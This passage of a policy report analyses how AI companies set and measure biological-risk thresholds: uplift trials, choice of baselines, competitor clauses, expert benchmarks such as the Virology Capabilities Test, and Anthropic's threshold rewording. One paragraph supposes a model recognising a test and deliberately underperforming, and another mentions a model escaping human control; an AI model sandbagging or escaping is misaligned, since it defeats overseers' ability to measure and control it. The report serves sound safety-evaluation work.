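| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based problems, novices | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 | about 12 |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory steps, novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells only, novices | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 13.5 |

The trial by Zhang and colleagues has the highest ratio but one of the smallest gains in points, slightly smaller than the gain for growing cells, where the ratio looks modest.

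### Who counts as a novice

Companies disagree about how much uplift is too much and about whose uplift matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compared the biology thresholds of six companies in its *Issue Brief* (2025). All of them require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or something similar, and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge what that means. Most mention people with little expertise, but Amazon refers to anyone who is not a "subject matter expert", Meta to small groups of "low or moderate skill", and Microsoft has separate levels for low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert users.

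Trials have to be more precise about who can take part, and they study different people. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, whatever they had studied. Half came from biological fields and 18% from the humanities or other non-scientific subjects. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level life sciences course but excluded anyone with a biology degree. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds and gave their written questions to people from subjects such as English and philosophy.

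A physics graduate who has never studied biology is a novice under Anthropic's threshold. That person could have joined the laboratory trial, but Gupta and colleagues would have excluded them as too inexperienced. A biology graduate who has spent a summer doing cell culture also fits Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, but would have been too experienced for both of the other trials.

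The result of an uplift trial can depend heavily on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose a model brings everyone to a 30% success rate on some task. Complete beginners who succeed 2% of the time without it would see a 15-fold increase, while biology students who succeed 15% of the time without it would see only a twofold increase. The same model would be far above a fivefold threshold in a trial of beginners and far below it in a trial of students.

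Real models may not bring everyone to the same level. In OpenAI's early study, the experts gained more than the students, perhaps because they could tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, though a trial of that size would easily miss a moderate difference.

Skill with AI matters too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who has never used AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of AI training before the trial, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Practice may matter less than the interviewee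 thought, or using a model more may not be the same as learning to use it well.

### What the trials cannot settle

Even the laboratory trial was small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, with only nine successes across both groups. By the usual approximation, a trial needs more than 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, but this one had 76 and 77.

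A trial that cannot detect a doubling may still rule out a larger effect. The confidence interval for the core steps ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so its upper end was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. A fivefold effect is therefore very unlikely for mid-2025 models, beginners and those laboratory tasks. Whether the trial is "inconclusive" depends on the threshold it is meant to inform.

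The participants also differ from the people the thresholds are about. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, but participants in its planning trial had no more than two days. Hong and colleagues allowed about 156 hours of laboratory time, which is much closer, but they provided the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. Students paid by the hour may give up sooner than a fanatic would, but they may also be more capable than most fanatics, so these differences could bias a trial in either direction.

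Most trials score text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experts could only estimate whether a plan would work, because nobody could carry it out. Graders may give credit for the fluent, complete-looking documents that language models are good at producing. Models from the same period more than tripled novices' scores on computer-based problems but did not increase completion of the core laboratory steps. These trials had different participants and tasks, so the gap does not purely reflect the difference between writing and doing, but it is a good reason not to treat a written score as a success rate.

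By the time the results of the laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended, they described outdated models. A model can even change during a trial. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, list deliberate underperformance as a weakness of standard automated tests. It is probably less likely in uplift trials, because real people ask the model muddled questions over hours or weeks. But if a scripted attacker had the same target and budget in dozens of conversations, the model could still recognise the test. If it then underperformed, the measured uplift would be too low, and comparing its users with a control group would not reveal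 this.

### How to run better trials

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three groups: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Without the third, researchers can't tell whether a person and a model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, since in several of their tests the person made the result worse. The AI-alone score also gives an idea of how much uplift might grow as people learn to use the model.

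Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report the ratio of the two groups' success rates, partly because they think it allows comparisons between different tasks. But it compares tasks poorly when their control groups' success rates differ, because the highest possible ratio differs too. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. In a small trial, it may only be chance. If people without AI succeed 2% of the time, a control group of ten will have no successes in about 82% of trials. Reporting both groups' success rates, with the ratio, the difference and the uncertainty around each, would avoid most of these problems.

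The 2026 papers also disagree about how much proof to demand. Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each measure when researchers test many at once, to avoid mistaking chance for an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that such corrections can hide real dangers, and that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want a company that reports "no uplift" to show that any effect lies within limits it set in advance, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

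For a safety threshold, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. Gupta and colleagues' rule is especially strict because it requires the model to help both with creating a plan and with improving one, while an attacker who already has a plan only needs help improving it. In chemistry, Gupta and colleagues found an operational gain when people revised existing plans, but the field did not meet their standard for material uplift.

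The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to keep a fixed version of the model available for the whole trial. They also want researchers to state exactly what the control group could use, which is much harder when that group already has AI. To deal with cheating, they suggest monitoring, separate rooms and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay. One interviewee complained that companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

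None of this makes trials fast enough to run for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with scores on cheaper automated tests, then predicting uplift for new models from their scores and running a full trial only when the prediction is worrying. This requires many comparable trials, and automated tests on which the newest models still get different scores, but biology is short of both. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the public evidence was too limited to support one.

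## Which tools the comparison group may use

Even if companies agreed on a common number for uplift, they would still have to agree on which tools the control group may use. The choice matters because most companies assess marginal risk, which depends on the baseline. Estimating total risk is much harder. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for calculating an absolute probability.

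### Five possible baselines

Companies can compare a new model with a world without AI, the world of some fixed year, their own previous model, everything already available, or one particular competitor's model.

Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic name different years. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares novices who have the model with novices who have "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", which was before ChatGPT. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has "the best AI models as of 2023", which would include GPT-4. The two thresholds concern different weapons, but any help that GPT-4 could give counts as uplift under OpenAI's wording and as part of the baseline under Anthropic's.

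Anthropic's wording has also changed. In May 2025 its threshold for novices referred to "2023-level online resources", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, but the current version gives no year. OpenAI has kept its 2021 baseline, which appears again in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covering its legal obligations. For the tier below, OpenAI compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date, so two neighbouring rows of the same table use different baselines.

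Companies compare a model with its predecessor mostly to decide when to reassess risk. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, it normally requires no new safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Such rules affect how soon anyone checks a risk threshold, though they are not thresholds themselves.

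Microsoft and Amazon both compare a model with tools that are already available. Microsoft considers the uplift over "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models", which are models that anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives attackers material uplift beyond published research and "existing tools", such as internet search. Amazon does not make clear whether those tools include other AI models, though Williams and colleagues think they might.

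A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that "would not occur without this particular model". The baseline therefore includes every comparable model from a competitor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares other companies' thresholds with Meta's cyber scenarios, several of which also require the model to do the job for significantly less than criminals charge on the black market. If criminals use AI to cut their own prices, a new model has to be cheaper still to meet that requirement.

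### How small steps add up

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, and each new model doubles the chance the previous one gave. A company's rule is to add safeguards when a model at least triples the baseline chance.

| Tools | Attacker's chance of success | Compared with the previous model | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | – | – |
| First model | 4% | 2 times | 2 times |
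| Second model | 8% | 2 times | 4 times |
| Third model | 16% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Fourth model | 32% | 2 times | 16 times |

The company never acts if it compares each model with the previous one, but it acts at the second model if it compares each with the world before AI. By the fourth model, an attacker's chance of success is 16 times what it was without AI, so 320 out of a thousand attackers would succeed instead of 20.

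The comparison with the previous model is also unlikely to show a tripling later, because tripling a 32% chance would require a model that succeeds 96% of the time.

The same progress is also less likely to trigger the safeguards if the company spreads it over more releases. If the company had skipped the first and third releases, each of the other two would have been a fourfold step and would have triggered the safeguards. If it had reached 32% in eight equal steps instead of four, each would have been about 1.4-fold.

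Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. They reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

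Under Meta's wording, the problem can arise without any gradual build-up. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 16%, neither is "uniquely enabling", because an attacker without one could use the other. Yet together they have made a successful attack eight times as likely. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its definition, and Meta may handle such a case more sensibly than a literal reading would.

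Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal puzzle. A worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that precautions at that mine would have changed nothing. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable anyway.

A post-AI baseline is still the right one for some decisions. In the doubling example, a company that withholds the fourth model can prevent attackers' chance from rising from 16% to 32%, but not the earlier rise from 2% to 16%, because the third model is already out. The comparison with the pre-AI world matters more to someone who can influence all the models, such as a government or the companies acting together.

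Alaga and Chen therefore ask developers to state which of the two baselines they are using, without asking them to drop either one. They also ask developers to be more open about what drives the risk and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last request is the hardest to meet, because no developer controls the total risk.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

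The safeguards a threshold triggers can change even if its baseline year is fixed. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, but its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

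Anthropic's 2023 exception was much narrower. It covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. From October 2024, the exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the whole protocol might depend on what others did. It removed that line in September 2025, but said it might still adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security.

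*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, points out that the company always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding.

The companies have a good argument. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it prevents little harm, while the filters still block legitimate researchers. Safeguards can also take substantial computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount needed, which a competitor without such monitoring could use for training. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may be unable to keep to a fixed historical standard unless the rest of the industry adopts one too.

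Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that companies can establish the facts it requires. A company first has to determine that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had trouble doing this even for its own Claude Opus 4, and a competitor's published results may come from different tests or be exaggerated. The company then has to show that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, some of which may be secret or undetectable from the model's behaviour. Finally, it has to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

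A company is more likely to lower its own safeguards if it overestimates the other model or underestimates that model's safeguards, and commercial pressure also favours lowering them. Even without such bias, a company that is 80% sure of each of three steps, with independent errors, should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion. Williams and colleagues found nothing in the frameworks on how companies would carry out these steps.

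For misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. Suppose two models each give an attacker a 16% chance of success, but only one has safeguards. If every attacker finds and uses the unprotected model, the safeguards on the other make no difference. If three in ten don't know about it or can't get it to work, those three keep their original 2% chance, and the average chance of success is 11.8%. Removing the safeguards from the other model would raise the average to 16%, an increase of more than a third.

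Combining models can pose more risk than using either one alone. In a two-stage task, one model might succeed 80% of the time at the first stage and 20% at the second, while another does the reverse. Either model alone would complete the task 16% of the time, but an attacker who used each for its stronger stage would succeed 64% of the time.

The argument works less well for accidents. If more people use poorly protected models, more of them are exposed to bad health advice, whatever a competitor does. It may be weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, where a second such model could double the risk. (If the two chances are independent, the combined figure is 1.99%.)

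OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits a decline in safeguards but doesn't prevent one. If every other company only has to be slightly stricter than the least careful one, they can all end up just above its level.

European transport regulation has a principle that almost reverses this, known by the French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. None of the models in the doubling example would pass, because each makes a successful attack more likely than before. Transport regulators use existing systems to set a minimum for new ones, whereas AI companies' clauses on competitors allow a poorly protected model to lower the requirement for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures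 because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a rule similar to the transport rule, under which developers would commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. The rule would still apply to each system separately, so total harm could rise as systems are added, just as a second railway that is as safe as the first adds accidents if it carries additional passengers.

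In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, delaying development if necessary. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless competitor is enough to make it lapse, so the promise still depends heavily on the least careful developer.

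Anthropic has also set conditions for arguing from marginal risk. If it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other models. That would address much of Alaga and Chen's concern, though it depends on an estimate of total risk that nobody yet knows how to make well.

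### The trouble with a fixed year

A fixed year prevents the doubling problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "shifting goalpost", in which a new model seems to add little because the tools around it have improved too, and a fixed year avoids this. But the Forum suspects a fixed year is too inflexible to last, partly because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper and easier to use, for example, novices may do better than they would have in 2021 even without a model.

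The greater difficulty is that researchers can't go back to 2021 to run a trial, so they have to put together a substitute from today's people and tools.

METR's second trial with software developers showed that it is hard to find people for a comparison group. METR thinks its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

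Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, so the true average saving is 20%. If three-quarters of the first half refuse to take part and everyone else agrees, the average saving among participants is 8%. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial.

The bias can also grow as AI improves. Suppose a better model saves the first half 60% of their time, but only one in twenty of them are still willing to work without it. The true average rises to 30%, while the average among participants falls below 3%. A company that relied on the trial would conclude that the better model helps less.

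Novices are easier to recruit because they have no established way of doing the task. The shortage is worse for thresholds that concern skilled workers, including thresholds about the pace of AI research.

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and AI wrote some of the pages they link to. Researchers can block chatbots and try to hide the summaries, but they cannot restore the web as it was in 2021. An undated comparison with "search engines", like the one in OpenAI's lowest biology tier, therefore becomes a baseline that includes AI, even if nobody changes the text.

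Blocking AI during the trial doesn't correct for earlier AI use, which may have changed people's skills in either direction. A student who has learned biology from a chatbot for three years brings some of that knowledge into the control group, which makes the measured uplift too small. A student who has always asked a chatbot may be worse at searching the literature than students were in 2021, which makes the measured uplift too large.

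Someone has to estimate how people would have done in the chosen year, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The panel forecast 12% for the control group in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, nearly twice the actual 6.6%. If a later model brought novices to 30%, that would be a 2.5-fold increase over the panel's estimate but a 4.5-fold increase over the measured rate. With a threefold trigger, the company would act if it used the measured rate but not if it used the estimate.

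A mark set against a fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between new models once they all exceed it. In the doubling example, every model from the second onwards is above the threefold mark. The safeguards rightly stay on, but the mark doesn't show whether the fourth model needs stronger ones than the second. The company can add a higher mark against the same baseline. The fourth model would be the first to pass a tenfold mark, for instance.

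### Running two control groups

One remedy is to run two control groups, one limited to dated tools and the other free to use whatever an attacker could get today. In a trial of the fourth model, 2% of people would succeed with dated tools, 16% with current tools and 32% with the new model. The company could then report that AI has added 30 percentage points in total, 16 of them from this model.

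The second control group matters most when the two comparisons give different results. Suppose that current tools already gave a 30% chance of success and the new model raised it to 32%. Withholding the model would achieve little, and a company with only the current-tools group would report almost no uplift. With both groups, it would also have to report that a successful attack was 16 times as likely as before AI. That is a strong reason to warn the government and invest in other defences, even if it is a poor reason to withhold this model.

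Besides an extra group, the design needs more people in each group, because the difference between current tools and the new model is smaller and therefore harder to detect. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 35 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 32%, and about 180 per group for the same chance of detecting one between 16% and 32%.

Researchers would also have to decide what "current tools" means. A determined attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, while an ordinary chatbot will refuse some of a participant's requests. If the current-tools group has only the chatbot, the trial will underestimate what is already possible and overestimate what the new model adds. Microsoft's wording, which includes open-weight models, is a better guide than Amazon's "existing tools".

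Adding a second control group does not make the dated one easier to fill. Participants have to accept assignment to any group, so researchers must exclude everyone who refuses to work without AI. Researchers could instead run the dated group once, while suitable people are still available, and reuse the result when they test later models, keeping the tasks, time limits and recruitment the same. They would then lose the protection of random assignment, since later recruits may differ from earlier ones. Periodically repeating a small dated group would reveal a large change in people's abilities, but not a modest one.

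Researchers can still run a comparison group without AI tools when the participants are novices in a supervised laboratory, but it may already be too late to do so with skilled programmers. In both cases, they should call the result a comparison with people working without AI, because it no longer represents the world of 2021 or 2023.

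## Expert performance as the trigger

Researchers can test a model alone and compare its score with one that experts set earlier. They recruit the experts once and can reuse the score for years, instead of recruiting a new control group for every model. The meaning of "expert level" then depends on how researchers recruited and tested that one group of experts.

### How researchers make an expert baseline

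Researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. For the best-known biology test of this kind, a pandemic-prevention group recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to world-leading specialists, and Anthropic thinks there may be hundreds of them. A model can easily outperform the recruited virologists and still be far behind the world-leading specialists.

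The choice of questions matters as much, because virologists specialise and asking each of them every question would lower the human score. SecureBio gave each expert questions from the areas they considered their own. This is fairer to the experts, but each takes a different, shorter test, and scores on short tests vary a lot by chance.

Chance matters most when researchers compare a model with the top-scoring person. Someone with a 22% chance of answering each question correctly gets two out of two about 5% of the time. If 30 such people each answer two questions, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets both right. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their field.

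The average expert score is steadier than the best expert's score, but it sets a lower threshold. Researchers can also use the median, which a few very high scores don't pull up, or a percentile such as the 75th. Scores also depend on time, pay and tools. An expert with ten minutes and a flat fee will probably do worse than the same expert with a day, a bonus and a search engine.

Readers need to know all of this to interpret a claim that a model "beats experts". Wei and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting human baselines. Companies' reports on their biology tests omit a lot of information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked several of these reports against STREAM, a set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.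 Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Developers also report different variants of SecureBio's virology test, and an expert average from one variant is a poor baseline for a model's score on another.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

That test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures troubleshooting skill. Each of its 322 questions presents a laboratory problem, usually with an image, and the person or model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted to capture the practical knowledge that virologists pass on in lab meetings and casual conversation. It focused on methods that could also help someone misuse a virus, but left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

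Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it set the human baseline by giving virologists questions from their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

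This score looks very low for people answering questions in their own field. The marking is probably part of the reason, because test-takers get no credit on a multiple-choice question unless they select all the correct answers. This all-or-nothing marking turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores. If a question has five statements to judge as true or false, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who judges each one correctly 88% of the time gets it right 53% of the time.

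The answer key also rewards agreement with a consensus, because a few virologists settled on each answer together. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio compares this to the wisdom of crowds, since a model is trained on the advice of many specialists. A model that beats the expert average has therefore beaten virologists working alone, but virologists in a real laboratory ask their colleagues, and a group of them would presumably score much higher.

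Model scores have risen well past the baseline:

| Model | Date | Score | Share of experts it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | Spring 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47.0% | – |
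| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | All |

Anthropic published the scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and SecureBio published the rest, so small differences between the two sets may not mean much. GPT-5.5 was the second model to outperform every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the newer OpenAI model also beat every expert on three related tests. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed Beam among the highest scorers on the virology test.

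### From warning to precondition

The expert average never served as an advance warning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but SecureBio discovered this about a year later, when it had finished building the test. Anthropic still uses the experts' 22.1% as its mark for "notable" performance, though its three most recent results in May 2026 (47%, 50% and 57.4%) were all more than twice that.

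If every new model beats the experts, that result gives a company no reason to treat one model differently from another. In a hypothetical example, a model that can give a novice serious help has a 90% chance of beating the experts, and one that can't has a 10% chance. Beating the experts then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, and failing to beat them divides the odds by nine. If both kinds of model always beat the experts, the result doesn't change the odds.

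Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level performance on the virology test as a "precondition", not a trigger. A model probably has to be able to troubleshoot experiments to help someone build a weapon, but many models can troubleshoot them without making an attack much more likely. Under the threshold they sketch for biology, safeguards would depend on how much AI raises the chance of success at the hardest stages, which are acquiring materials, preparing the agent and spreading it. They concede that nobody yet has good estimates for those stages.

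The human baseline has gone stale faster than the test. Anterola and colleagues point out that scores of about 52% leave considerable room for improvement, so the test can still show which models know more. It is hard to say how much room, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key. If the models are right about some of them, a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

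Raising the threshold from the average expert to the best one doesn't help for long, because leading models have passed both. The next baseline would be a panel of experts, but the answer key already comes from small groups of experts. A model that matched such a panel perfectly would score 100%, and the test could not measure any improvement beyond that.

All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* exceeded the expert baseline of 31% on a related test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other. Beam came first with 61%, but SecureBio had measured 64.7% for GPT-5.5 seven months earlier, so the order at the top may depend on who runs the test and which models they include.

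A threshold that serves only as a precondition could still let companies clear weak models quickly, provided that a low score shows a lack of knowledge. But a low score may instead reflect refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. A model that answers one question in ten and gets 70% of those right scores 7% if refusals count as errors. That score would wrongly suggest that an attacker who got past the refusals would have a model far less capable than the experts.

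### Ranking a model among job candidates

For novel weapons, Anthropic also measures models against people on a practical design task. Anyone designing a new biological agent has to predict how changes to a genetic sequence will affect its function. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, test this skill on RNA sequences without giving the model their origin or purpose.

The model receives a small set of sequences and a measurement of how well each performs an unnamed function. It has to find the pattern, predict the results for other sequences and propose new ones that perform as well as possible. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and about 0 if it guesses. The design score is the true performance of the best sequence it proposes. Dyno has never published the sequences or the objectives, so a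 model can't have memorised the answers.

Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as candidates from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, so they probably had more reason to try hard than paid volunteers would. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model gets two hours of computing tools, a graphics processor and a million tokens (word fragments), and makes eight attempts. Anthropic compares the model's average score with both the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score.

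Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview passed the lower mark and reached the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic regards the task as an early indicator because a model would need this skill, but also much else, to design a novel agent.

This is a better baseline than most, but 57 people are too few to locate a percentile precisely. Even if they were a random sample of the field, the 75th percentile among them could lie anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the field. Using the model's average also favors people in the comparison, since an attacker could run the model many times and test the best designs. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of beating the best person, at least one of eight attempts would do so 90% of the time.

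The human ranking has already become less useful for comparing models. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on overall prediction, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768, and scored above the 90th percentile of people. But on the top 5% of sequences, which matter most to a designer, Opus 4.8 did no better than chance (−0.029), while Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Mythos Preview's typical designs were also better. Anthropic found that these narrower measures separated recent models more clearly, but it has no human scores for them.

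Anthropic also ran a version in which models could study eight earlier attempts and had 24 hours with computing tools. Both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 benefited. Real design work involves repeated attempts, so this version is probably more informative about the risk, but Dyno's candidates had never done the task this way, so Anthropic could not rank the models among them.

### How Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold

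The sequence-design task is evidence for a threshold that Anthropic has worded in three ways. In March 2025, the threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes, according to the change log in Anthropic's current policy. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with models able to "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The weapons had to have the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept that text in early April, as did version 3.2 at the end of the month.

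Anthropic was already dissatisfied with the threshold's wording. In the April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that "at face value" Opus 4.7 and "many models already" significantly helped people working on such weapons. It called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. It said the model had not crossed the threshold and that it would probably revise the wording.

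The revision came with version 3.3 on May 26, 2026, and version 3.4 keeps it.

| | February to May 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" attackers | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
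| Human comparison | None | One of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the new text, the threshold requires that a team with the model be able to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of those specialists. A footnote to the word "otherwise" sets 2023 as the comparison year.

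In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic printed the old and new wording side by side and called the change "a clarification of the intent". It believes its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. On its policy page, Anthropic says it "revises" the threshold to better track the threat it is concerned about.

### A repair or a moved bar

The rewording can be defended as a repair because the word "help" was too broad. A good textbook significantly helps a team of experts, and so does a model that saves them a month of reading, but neither necessarily makes a catastrophe much more likely. If the old wording already covered models that posed little danger when Anthropic wrote it, the threshold was badly set and rewriting it was the right remedy.

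Anthropic seems to have been applying something like the new standard before it wrote it down. It had concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those weaknesses are good reasons to think the model couldn't replace a leading specialist, but much weaker reasons to think it couldn't significantly help a team that already had one. The new standard is stricter in one respect, since a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 now counts.

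The main argument for calling this a moved bar is the timing. Anthropic acknowledged in April that models met the threshold as worded, and in May it changed the wording without declaring the threshold crossed. Its own tests, including the uplift trials with experts, had also measured how much models helped. The phrase "significantly help" remains in the threshold for known weapons, where its vagueness matters little because Anthropic already applies the safeguards.

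The new wording also adds some cases and removes others, so it is more than a clarification. A model that halves the time an experienced weapons team needs would probably have met the old threshold, but it may not meet the new one because it doesn't replace anyone. Such a model is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic said when it released Opus 4.8 that it was uncertain how much the model could speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. Conversely, a model that replaces a specialist on a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 meets only the new threshold.

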